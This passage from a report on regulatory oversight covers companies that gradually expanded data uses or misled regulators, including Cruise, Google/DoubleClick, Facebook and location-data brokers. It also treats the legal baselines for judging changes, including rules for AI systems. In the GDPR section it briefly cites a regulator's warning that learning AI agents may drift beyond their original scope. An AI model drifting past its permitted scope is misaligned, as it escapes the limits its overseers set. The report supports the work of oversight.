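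Cruise, a subsidiary of GM, went through these stages in San Francisco. It received a permit for driverless testing in 2020 and one for limited deployment in 2021. In June 2022 the CPUC let it charge for driverless rides in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In August 2023 the commission extended this to the whole city at all hours. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

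On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met with the DMV the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full footage on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information.

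Cruise maintained that it had shown the complete video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole recording but that a poor internet connection had interfered. The staff knew about the dragging and chose to rely on the video instead of describing it. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that the staff had set out to deceive the DMV. But in a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false written report to influence the national road safety regulator's investigation.

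That agreement carried a $500,000 fine. The road safety regulator imposed a further $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports left out the dragging, and the CPUC imposed $112,500. Cruise was spending well over a billion dollars a year, so losing the permits mattered far more than the fines. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

Staged approval therefore gave California a sanction that Portland lacked, and the DMV used it within two weeks of seeing the full footage. But the DMV still had to rely on the company's account, and the omission came out because two agencies compared what they knew. The comparison with Greyball also makes the permit system look better than it should, because a collision on a busy street leaves witnesses, unlike a false map on an inspector's phone.

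Other firms have continued through the stages. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, won CPUC approval to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula in March 2024. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger driverless area across the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California, but Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to carry passengers there. Tesla started a Bay Area ride service in 2025 under an ordinary charter-carrier permit, with human drivers supervising its software. That arrangement rests on much the same distinction Levandowski drew in 2016, although Tesla did obtain a permit to carry passengers. Since July 2026, a state law has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives the DMV another source of information besides the companies.

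| Step | How it came out | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| Uber operates in San Francisco without a carrier permit, 2010 | City and state agencies saw the public service. | Months at most |
| An Uber manager tracks a reporter with God View, November 2014 | The manager told the reporter, and BuzzFeed published the story. | Weeks for this incident; unknown for earlier uses |
| Uber blocks Portland inspectors with Greyball, December 2014 | Inspectors noticed cancelled rides at once. Employees described the software to the New York Times. | 27 months for the method |
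| Uber cuts computer access during raids, from November 2014 | Some investigators saw screens go dark. Bloomberg revealed the tool, and MacGann later leaked the messages. | More than three years for the tool; more than seven for the messages |
| Uber stops most monitoring of staff access to data, August 2015 | The FTC investigated Uber's public promise. | Up to two years |
| Uber conceals a data breach, November 2016 | Uber disclosed it after a change of chief executive. | One year |
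| Uber offers self-driving rides without a testing permit, December 2016 | The DMV knew before the public launch. | None for the rides; disputed for the earlier tests |
| Cruise omits the dragging from its account of a crash, October 2023 | Another government agency told the DMV. | About ten days |

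## Ad tech and data brokers: how the uses of data widened

Uber's unlicensed cars were easy to spot, but a firm can put stored data to a new use without outsiders noticing. AI developers can do this with stored conversations, and FTC staff warned them in 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to permit it may break the law. Advertising companies faced the same temptation earlier, and enough time has passed to compare some of their promises with what they later did.

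### Google and DoubleClick

DoubleClick placed display advertisements on other companies' websites and recognised returning visitors through cookies, small text files that identify a browser without naming the person using it. In 1999 it bought a data broker that held people's names and addresses, but it sold the broker at a loss after an FTC investigation, according to ProPublica. DoubleClick also promised not to combine its cookie data with information that identified people unless they explicitly agreed.

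In 2007 Google agreed to buy DoubleClick for $3.1 billion (*Privacy groups*, The Christian Science Monitor). Google had the names of many people through Gmail and its other services, so the merger would put names and browsing records under one owner. The companies told the FTC that they did not intend to merge their datasets.

The commission cleared the deal in December by four votes to one. In the FTC's *Statement of Federal Trade Commission Concerning Google/DoubleClick* (2007), the majority said that it had no legal authority to impose merger conditions unrelated to competition, and that privacy rules for a single company could harm competition. Harbour, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, asked why Google would pay billions of dollars for DoubleClick if it did not mean to combine the data. Because the companies' assurances were not binding, she suggested a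 temporary firewall between the datasets that auditors could check.

In March 2012 Google replaced more than 60 privacy policies with one, which allowed it to combine data on a signed-in user's activity across its services. DoubleClick's data stayed separate. Google argued in *Updating our privacy policies and terms of service* (2012) that regulators wanted shorter policies and that combined data would improve its products, for example by adding users' own photos to their search results. It announced the change by email and on its homepage five weeks beforehand, so nobody had to uncover it.

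Europe's data protection authorities investigated jointly through the Article 29 Working Party (2012). They objected that Google could now combine almost any data from any service for any purpose. They accepted some combinations, such as showing a user's contacts in Calendar, but found that Google had no valid legal ground for others. Privacy International's *Google merges privacy policies and data across services* lists what national regulators did next. France fined Google €150,000, and Spain fined it €900,000 over this and two other complaints. The UK regulator imposed no fine, but Google agreed to test on users any further policy changes it made in the next two years. In the United States, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued to make the FTC enforce an earlier settlement against the change, according to EPIC's *French Data Protection Authority Fines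 Google for Data Consolidation* (2014). The courts declined to intervene, and Google kept the unified policy.

The DoubleClick promise still limited the advertising that Google could sell. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)*, the Australian judge Yates (2022) found from internal documents that Google expected significantly more revenue if users released it from the promise. Google's internal name for the project to get their consent was Narnia 2.0. In 2015 and 2016 Google tested drafts of a consent request in four countries, and according to one document, the aim was to "Maximise conversion". Most participants did not understand that the change would combine their data, and few read the text closely. Google kept revising the request and removed the word "privacy" from it.

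From 28 June 2016, Google showed existing users a notice headed "Some new features for your Google Account". If they clicked "I agree", Google could store their activity on other companies' websites and apps in their named accounts and use it to target advertisements across the web. Existing users could decline, but Google switched the features on by default for new accounts. On 28 June it also deleted the DoubleClick promise from its privacy policy and wrote instead that activity elsewhere "may be associated" with personal information, depending on the user's settings.

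Technology reporters at first described the notice as a new set of user controls. ProPublica explained its significance in October, nearly four months after the launch. Google told The Register (2016) that the system was "completely opt-in", which was true only of existing users. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, says it learned of the conduct through a broad inquiry into digital platforms. It sued Google in July 2020, four years after the change.

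The ACCC lost. Yates held that a reasonable person who read the first page of the notice would have understood the request, and that the new policy wording merely reflected each user's choice. The ACCC had called no consumers as witnesses, and its expert had not tested her account of how people would read the notice. The case also did not cover new users, for whom the default mattered most.

Yates also found that Google had never joined the DoubleClick cookie data to named accounts. Google used other technical methods to add information about consenting users' activity on other sites and apps to their accounts. An auditor who checked only whether the cookie data had stayed separate would therefore have found no change in 2016, although Google could now use browsing records in much the way that critics of the merger had feared.

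Narnia 2.0 was deliberate, but these records contain no evidence that Google planned it in 2007. Harbour had foreseen the risk almost nine years before Narnia 2.0. The FTC examined competition, the Europeans examined one policy, and the Australian court examined one notice and its accompanying policy update. None of them had the task of comparing Google's use of data in 2016 with the assurances of 2007.

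### Facebook

Facebook let users restrict their profile information to "Only Friends". In May 2007 it opened the site to outside developers, and an app that one person installed could then also read information about that person's friends. The FTC's *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012) alleges that the "Only Friends" setting did not stop these apps. A setting on another page did, but Facebook described it as controlling what was available to applications "you use", so people who used no apps had no reason to look there.

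In December 2009 Facebook made every user's name, profile picture, gender, friend list and some other details public. It also overrode the choice of about 586,000 people who had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their information. Facebook announced the changes in a multi-page notice that promised users "more control" and let them keep their old settings for ten other types of information. By the following Monday, 220 million people had gone through the notice, and about half had accepted the more public settings that Facebook recommended, according to *Facebook Privacy Changes Break the Law, Privacy Groups Tell FTC*.

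The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to the FTC about a week after the change. Facebook replied that it had discussed its plans with regulators beforehand, including the FTC (Associated Press, *Privacy watchdog files complaint against Facebook*, 2009). Detection was quick, but the remedy, an FTC order, did not become final until August 2012. The order required Facebook to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings and to undergo outside assessments for 20 years (FTC, 2011). Facebook did not admit breaking the law.

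Facebook continued to let apps collect data about their users' friends. The FTC (2019) alleges that Facebook added a warning about these apps to its main privacy page in May 2012 and removed it four months after the order became final. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this collection, but it privately gave existing apps another year. Some sharing continued until at least June 2018, more than eleven years after it began.

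Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, took advantage of the extra year. His personality quiz collected data from the people who installed it and from their friends, and he passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The affair involved as many as 87 million Facebook users, according to The Washington Times (2019). The Guardian reported on the data collection in December 2015, but the FTC did not open its investigation until March 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee had given journalists a fuller account.

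Facebook argued that Kogan had broken its rules by passing on the data, and that it had demanded the data's deletion when it found out. But the FTC alleged that Facebook generally gave developers access without screening them, then enforced its rules inconsistently, often depending on whether it profited from the developer. On that account, Facebook had made its users a promise that depended on thousands of other companies following its rules, and had done little to make them comply.

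The FTC approved a $5 billion penalty against Facebook by three votes to two (McLaughlin and Stoller, 2019, *Facebook $5 Billion U.S. Privacy Settlement Approved by FTC*). It was by far the largest privacy penalty any company had faced, though only about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had collected phone numbers for account security and then used them for advertising. Like the email assistant's training on stored messages, this put old data to a new use, and the new order prohibited it.

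The 2019 order also requires Facebook to review the privacy effects of every new or modified product before release, which is per-step review. The order's clause on facial recognition is closer to cumulative review, because Facebook must obtain new consent for any use that materially exceeds what it previously disclosed to users.

### WhatsApp

When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, WhatsApp told its users that nothing would change for them. Facebook told the European Commission, which was reviewing the merger, that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. Facebook repeated this when asked directly, and the Commission cleared the deal that October.

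In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. Existing users had 30 days to refuse the use of their data for advertising. The announcement alerted the European Commission, two years after Facebook's original statements. *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reports the Commission's finding that automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this.

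Facebook admitted the breach but said its errors were unintentional. The Commission concluded that the company had been at least negligent, and gave it credit for cooperating. The merger approval stood because officials in 2014 had also considered the possibility of matching and had still found no harm to competition. The fine was for misinforming the Commission and did not require Facebook to stop sharing data. European data protection authorities dealt with the sharing separately.

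In January 2021 WhatsApp told users that they would have to accept new terms to keep using the service. It said the update mainly concerned messages to businesses, and that private chats would remain encrypted. Many people objected, and the company postponed the deadline from February to May.

India's competition authority compared the new terms with those of 2016 and found that users had lost the chance to opt out. In November 2024 it fined Meta (formerly Facebook) 2.13 billion rupees (about $25 million) and barred WhatsApp for five years from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising. An appeals tribunal upheld the fine in November 2025 but lifted the ban. The following month the tribunal clarified that users must still have a choice about sharing their data for advertising. Meta and WhatsApp took the case to India's Supreme Court.

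### Location data: a chain of firms

In these three sequences, an investigator could compare a company's earlier promises with its later conduct. Location data often passes through a chain of companies, and its use can expand although none of them changes its policy. A typical route has five stages:

1. A weather app asks for the phone's location so that it can show a local forecast, and the user agrees.
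2. The app contains a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code from another company. Developers add SDKs to save work or earn money. A location SDK sends its owner the phone's coordinates with an advertising identifier, a code that distinguishes the phone from others.
3. The app may also sell advertising space through automated auctions. Its request for bids can include the phone's location, which then reaches the losing bidders as well as the winner.
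4. Brokers collect these records, combine them with other data and sell them, often to other brokers.
5. The final buyer may be an advertiser, an investor or a contractor working for a government agency.

The advertising identifier does not contain a name, but a phone that is at one house every night and at one office every weekday is easy to connect with a person. The same location records can show visits to a clinic, a church or a domestic violence shelter. The FTC has brought cases against companies at several stages of this chain.

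| Company | Role in the chain | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Mode, later Outlogic | Ran its own apps, supplied an SDK to others and sold location data | It did not tell users that government contractors would receive their data, and ignored some opt-outs. | The order became final in April 2024. It bans the sale of sensitive location data. |
| InMarket | Ran shopping apps and supplied an SDK to more than 300 others | Its consent screens mentioned shopping rewards and reminders, but not advertising profiles. | The order became final in May 2024. It bans the sale or licensing of precise location data. |
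| Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel | Bought data from other suppliers and sold it to businesses and government agencies | They kept using data after learning that people had not given informed consent. | The order became final in January 2025. It restricts sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. |
| Mobilewalla | Collected data from advertising auctions and other brokers | It kept location data from auctions that it had not won. | The order became final in January 2025. It bans collecting auction data for any purpose except bidding. |
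| Kochava | Bought and resold location data | Its customers could trace people to sensitive places. | A judge dismissed the first complaint in 2023 but allowed an amended one to proceed in February 2024. |

Journalists exposed two of these businesses. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2020 that US immigration authorities were buying Venntel's data. That November, Vice's technology site Motherboard traced data from a Muslim prayer app through X-Mode to US military contractors. Within weeks, Apple and Google told developers to remove X-Mode's SDK, but the FTC took more than three years to announce its case.

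Mobilewalla drew attention in June 2020 by publishing an analysis of the race and age of people at protests over the murder of George Floyd. The FTC examined Kochava's product directly. Kochava had offered a free sample covering more than 61 million devices on an online marketplace. These lags are measured from the first publicity, but the practices had begun earlier, so the lags understate how long people went without knowing where their data was going.

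Kochava argued that its suppliers had obtained people's consent and that its data did not identify anyone by name. Outlogic said the FTC had found no instance of anyone misusing its data. These arguments have some merit when each company is considered separately. The weather app did ask for permission, the SDK's owner had a contract with the app, and the broker had a contract with the SDK's owner. A government agency could say that it was buying what any company could buy. But the person who agreed to a local forecast never agreed to the whole sequence, and no company was responsible for asking for that consent.

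The three competing explanations also become harder to apply to a chain of companies. Each company can deliberately make its own small expansion without any of them intending the total, so the chain can drift, and a search through one firm's emails for an overall plan will probably find nothing.

Driving data from General Motors (GM) passed through fewer companies. GM's Smart Driver feature, which it presented as a way to improve driving habits, recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night trips. GM sold the records to LexisNexis and Verisk, which supplied them to insurers. The New York Times revealed this in March 2024. One driver had asked LexisNexis for his file after his insurance premium rose by 21 percent, and received more than 130 pages on his household's trips.

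GM stopped supplying both companies that month and soon closed Smart Driver. GM said it had meant the feature to encourage safer driving. The FTC alleged that GM had enrolled people through a confusing process and collected some cars' precise locations as often as every three seconds. The FTC's order, which became final in January 2026, bars GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' consent before collecting most such data.

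Facebook's data also moved through a short chain, from Facebook to Kogan's app to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook and GM controlled the data at its source and could cut off the companies that received it. No single company had that control over the trade in location data. The FTC's orders against X-Mode, InMarket and Gravy therefore require each company to check that its suppliers obtained people's consent, rather than rely on a contract alone. But an order binds only the company it names, so an app can still sell its data to another broker.

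## Setting a baseline and knowing which changes count in law

When Google deleted the DoubleClick promise from its privacy policy in June 2016, anyone could confirm the deletion because Google publishes its old policies. Firms seldom publish old versions of consent screens, default settings or an agent's permissions, so a regulator or watchdog that wants to compare a product with an earlier version usually has to record that version while it is still in use.

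### Recording the starting state

A firm can replace a web page or update an app without leaving a public trace, so the record has to be somewhere the firm can't edit it. An investigator can make one in four steps:

1. Save everything a user can see, including the privacy policy, consent screens, settings pages and help pages. Note the date, web address, app version and country, and whether the account is new, since new and existing users may get different defaults.
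2. Test what the product does and save the results.
3. Compute a cryptographic hash of each file. This is a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters even one character.
4. Deposit the hashes with someone else, such as another regulator, on a recorded date. Put later findings in new files and leave the old ones alone.

A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since the deposit, but not that it was accurate to begin with, so it helps if two people make copies independently.

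Regulators can also make the firm keep records. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) required the company to keep a dated copy of each different privacy statement, with its full web address, for five years. It did not have to keep an amended page if the amendment left its duties under the order unaffected, so the company itself judged which small edits to keep. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, now lets the AI Office order the firms it supervises to retain documents. The office's remit includes most assistants whose provider also developed the underlying model.

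The record itself can fit on a page. This one describes the invented email assistant at launch.

| Item | Launch version | Evidence to save |
|---|---|---|
| Systems it can reach | The user's mailbox, to read only | The consent screen and the exact permissions the app requests |
| Actions it can take | Searches mail and answers questions about it | Results of test requests, including requests to send or delete a message |
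| Actions that need approval | None, because it can't act outside the app | The settings page of a new account, showing every default |
| What it remembers | Nothing from earlier conversations | Results of a test in a new conversation |
| What trains models | No user data | The privacy policy and a written answer from the firm |
| Who receives data | The firm and its hosting company | The firm's list of suppliers |
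| How long the firm keeps data | Until the user deletes a message or closes the account | The firm's retention schedule |

An outsider can at least partly test the first four items, but has to rely mainly on the firm's word for the other three. The record should say which entries someone has tested. If nobody knows an answer, it should say "unknown", because a later reader could take a blank to mean "none".

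### Choosing the baseline

The first release is the obvious baseline because the firm can't change its date later and a comparison with it includes every step since. However, a first release is often little more than a trial, and almost any successful product will look very different after five years. A large difference is therefore a reason to look closer but doesn't show that anything is wrong.

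The last full assessment is a fairer baseline for a product that has earned wider permissions, because someone has examined the whole product and recorded the reasons for accepting it. But this baseline moves with each new assessment. If the email firm reassessed its product after every update and compared it only with the previous assessment, it would again be reviewing each step separately. The AI Act also requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so many assistants may never have one.

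For personal data, the best baseline is what the firm told people when it collected the data, which can differ between users of the same product. Suppose the email firm starts training on stored messages a year after launch. It told a customer who joined in the third month that it stored mail only to keep search fast, while a customer who joined in the fifteenth month could read about the training before signing up. The firm broke its word only to the first customer. To apply this baseline, an auditor needs every version of the policy and a way to match each stored message to the version that applied when it arrived. The baseline covers only data, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether the assistant should be paying bills.

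An auditor can use all three baselines, since keeping the launch record permanently costs almost nothing and doesn't rule out the other two. The law is less flexible because each rule has its own point of comparison.

| Rule | What it compares the change with | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | What the firm promised when it collected the data | In force |
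| GDPR, new uses of data | The purpose for which the firm collected the data | In force |
| GDPR, impact assessments | The existing assessment | In force |
| EU AI Act, "substantial modification" | The first conformity assessment | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's current framework or model | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's current framework or model | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
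| EU code of practice | The current framework or report on the model | Voluntary, and already operating |

### Changing the rules for old data

From at least 2000, Gateway Learning promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. It also promised never to give anyone information about children under 13. In April 2003 it began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with the age range and gender of their children. On 20 June it posted a new privacy policy that allowed it to share names, addresses and phone numbers, but it did nothing to alert customers to the change. It earned about $4,608 from the rentals before suspending them in July.

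The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004) alleges that the company deceived customers by breaking these promises and by failing to notify them of a material change, as it had said it would. The FTC also called it unfair to apply the new policy to data collected under the old one. A practice is unfair in this sense if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) identified the injury as unwanted junk mail and sales calls, so it did not have to be dramatic to count.

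Gateway's case was the FTC's first over a material change to a privacy policy. Howard Beales, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, summed up the principle in ClickZ's *"Hooked on Phonics" Firm Settles FTC Privacy Charges*: "You can change the rules, but not after the game has been played." Gateway settled without admitting it had broken the law, so no court tested the FTC's theory.

A baseline needs more than documents. Gateway changed its conduct about two months before it changed its policy, so someone watching only the policy would have noticed nothing until June.

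The FTC also used two different baselines. In the complaint, it compared Gateway's conduct with the company's "original promise". The order covered future changes and required Gateway to get customers' opt-in consent before applying "a material change from the previous version" of its policy to data it already held. A firm under a similar order could try to avoid this requirement by making a large change through a series of revisions, each too small to be material compared with the previous version. The FTC could still compare the firm's conduct with the original promise if it had a copy.

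FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI training in 2024. They cited a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had retroactively expanded the kinds of third parties it could share customers' data with. Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) advises companies to give explicit notice of any change to a privacy policy and never to apply changes retroactively. That advice is safe but goes further than the FTC did. The staff wrote only that a surreptitious, retroactive change "may be" unlawful, and the Gateway order allowed retroactive changes for customers who opted in.

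Much falls outside this rule. A firm can announce a new use clearly and apply it only to data it collects afterwards. It can also write a policy at launch that is so vague that later changes break no promise. The Gateway order also did not settle what other privacy laws require. In a letter about the case, the FTC (2004) explained that the order did not interpret or alter the federal law on financial privacy.

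### New purposes and new risks under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't depend on a promise. Article 5 requires a firm to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and forbids it to use the data later in a way that is incompatible with them. Unless the firm has consent or a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) tells it to consider:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
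- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- how sensitive the data is
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption.

Because each change is compared with the original purpose, splitting it into small steps shouldn't help a firm. The weakness is that the firm wrote the original purpose and makes the first judgement itself, usually in private. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO advises organisations that use AI agents to define their purposes separately at each stage of processing. The ICO, which applies the UK's version of the GDPR, described this advice as early thinking, not formal guidance.

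Article 35 separately requires a firm to assess the impact on people before starting any processing likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The firm must review that assessment, where necessary, at least when the risk changes. This wording is unusually helpful against incremental expansion, because the risk of an old permission can change even if the permission doesn't. But the firm has to notice the change, and the ICO warned that agents which learn from their surroundings may drift from their original scope. It also found it unclear whether organisations can monitor agents effectively at scale. The GDPR doesn't require firms to publish these assessments, so an outsider may never learn whether a review took place.

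The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, some of which concern AI development, so an investigator should check the current text before relying on these articles.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system will have to repeat its conformity assessment after a substantial modification. *Recital 128* of the Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. If the system's intended purpose changes, the provider should treat it as a new system.

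The recital exempts systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and covered them in the initial assessment. Without this exemption, a provider might have to repeat the assessment every time such a system adapted. Because a provider can write its description of these changes broadly, an auditor should save the description with the assessment and check whether each later change falls within it.

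The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), national market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although enforcement in practice depends on each country having set up its authority.

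The delay also creates a new baseline. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start will escape them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. One unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. The European Union explains that this exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", but then says that a "significant change" ends it. Neither phrase clearly covers a series of small design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For other systems, a regulator without a record of the design just before the deadline will struggle to show later that the design has changed.

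### Changes to a developer's own safety rules

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When a developer relaxes its framework, every later model only has to pass a weaker test, so California and New York require developers to disclose such changes.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. The framework duties apply only to those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define that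 term. A developer could therefore make several changes that it considers immaterial without justifying any of them.

Developers must also publish a report on each new or "substantially modified" model by the time they release it. Large developers also set the threshold for a substantial modification, because the law requires them to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A watchdog should take particular care to save that passage, since a small edit to it could remove the need for many later reports.

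SB 53 adds up small steps in one place, its computing threshold. When a developer calculates whether a model has passed 10^26 operations, it must include the original training and all later fine-tuning, so it can't stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same wording on changes to frameworks and models, including the 30-day limit (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but its duties don't begin until the following January.

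The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about small changes. It calls for developers of the most capable models to attach a changelog to every update of their framework, whether or not the change is material. The changelog must give the date and explain how and why the text has changed. The AI Office gets the unredacted version within five business days after the developer confirms the update. The public may get only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

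Signatories also write a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. They must update the report if something materially undermines that justification. Samwald and colleagues list access to additional tools and new integrations as possible examples. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed. Regular updates can reveal an accumulation of small changes that a materiality test would miss.

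The code is voluntary, and the European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", but the underlying duties are binding. They have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The email assistant under these rules

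Suppose the email firm has customers in the EU and the United States and builds its assistant on another company's model.

| Update | Rules that probably apply | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies | None of these triggers | Software now writes in the user's name. |
| Sends a reply after approval | None of these triggers | The assistant can now reach people outside the firm's customer base. |
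| Trains on stored messages unless the user objects | The FTC's position on old data, the GDPR's limits on new purposes, and a GDPR impact assessment | In the United States, the firm can train on mail that arrives after a clear notice. |
| Sends replies without approval | A review of the GDPR impact assessment | The firm decides whether the risk has changed and doesn't have to publish its answer. |
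| Pays bills | A review of the GDPR impact assessment, as well as separate laws on payments | A payments regulator may not ask how the assistant came to act without approval. |

Training on stored messages is the easiest step to challenge. The firm had said it kept the messages only for search, so the FTC could treat an opt-out as inadequate for messages the firm already held. The GDPR also protects the people who wrote to the firm's customers, but the FTC would have a harder case on their behalf because the firm had promised them nothing.

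Regulators would find it harder to act against the wider permissions. The assistant isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the rule on substantial modifications wouldn't apply even after December 2027. That could change if the firm marketed it for sorting job applications, because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. In the United States, the FTC could object to automatic sending if the firm had promised always to ask first, but it wouldn't have that ground if the firm had never mentioned approval.

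The framework laws add little, because the email firm didn't develop the model. Under SB 53, even a large developer could release four of the five updates without modifying its model or framework, since they change only the product around the model. Training on stored messages changes the model, but the developer applies its own criteria to decide whether the change is substantial enough to require a new report. The EU code would require the same developer to consider whether the new tools had undermined its earlier assessment. But the code concerns large-scale risks to society, and a mail assistant with a monthly spending limit might not affect those risks much.

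None of these rules requires anyone to compare the fifth version's permissions and data practices with those at launch. The GDPR's review requirement comes closest, because the firm should reopen its original assessment once later updates have made it riskier to let the assistant read mail. A data protection authority can demand to see the result and, if it has the launch record, can check whether the firm considered all five updates or only the last.

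## Comparing successive versions of policies and safety commitments

Once an authority has the launch record, it can compare the firm's documents from that time with today's. This takes few resources and no cooperation from the firm, since most of the texts are public. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on a large scale for firms whose language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers 74 versions of privacy policies, dated between February 2021 and July 2025, and 115 supporting documents such as help articles and addenda. The documents come from 11 providers in five countries, but the 74 policy versions come from only nine of them, because the study leaves out the main policies of Google and Meta, which cover their whole businesses.

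### Matching sentences

The method has four steps, and a regulator could repeat them with free software:

1. Download archived copies of each policy, remove menus and footers, and discard duplicates.
2. Split each version into sentences and ignore those that reappear unchanged in the next version.
3. Pair each remaining old sentence with the most similar new sentence that has no partner yet. If their similarity is above 0.5, label the pair "modify". Otherwise label the old sentence "delete".
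4. Label every new sentence left over "add".

This produced 3,463 edits. Two of the researchers then sorted the edits by subject and agreed on 92.8 percent of them before discussing the rest.

The similarity score comes from a standard tool in the Python programming language. If two sentences have T characters between them, and M characters of one match characters of the other in the same order, then

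similarity = 2M / T

Identical sentences score 1, and sentences with no matching characters score 0. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both versions. The French developer Mistral once wrote that it would "use best practices to filter out" personal data, and later changed "best" to "good". Only four of the 32 characters in that phrase differ, so the two versions score 2 × 28 / 64, or about 0.88. If an email firm deleted "do not" from "We do not use your messages to train our models", the old and new sentences would score 0.92, although the firm would have reversed its promise.

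The score helps find matching pairs of sentences, but it doesn't measure how much an edit matters, so a person still has to read them. An auditor who skips the most similar pairs to save time will miss some of the worst changes. If a firm rewrites a sentence so heavily that the score falls below 0.5, the program lists the old and new versions as an unrelated deletion and addition, and the reader has to notice that they belong together.

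Tao and colleagues compared each version with the one before it, which works for a history of edits but reviews each step separately. A regulator looking for gradual expansion should also run the program on the baseline and the current version. Both comparisons are useful. OpenAI, for example, removed "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European policy and later put it back. Comparing consecutive versions shows both edits, which a comparison of the first and last versions would miss. But if a firm weakens the same sentence five times, only the longer comparison shows the original promise next to the current wording.

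### What the providers changed

Most of the edits were additions. They were concentrated in the sections on data the provider itself collects and the sections for particular audiences, such as Californians or Europeans. Many accompanied a new product, and others followed action by a regulator, usually after a delay. OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds and its model training a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, added a section for Europe nearly three months after Ireland's data protection authority went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train Grok. A 2023 US executive order on AI had no visible effect on the policies.

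Tao and colleagues compared the edits with only 18 events and treated the matches as correlations. An edit that coincides with a firm's own product launch is also weak evidence of boundary pushing, because a firm should disclose new data collection when it starts.

Some edits weakened commitments. In May 2025 Mistral deleted a statement that it used "commercially reasonable efforts" to remove identifying details before training on users' data. xAI, which had treated everyone under 18 as a child, lowered the limit to 13. OpenAI replaced references to California's privacy law with "local law", which is vaguer but lets one section cover the growing number of states with such laws. Other edits made the text stricter. OpenAI added "only" to a sentence about when its suppliers may store personal information, which gives regulators a limit to enforce.

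### Trackers and false alarms

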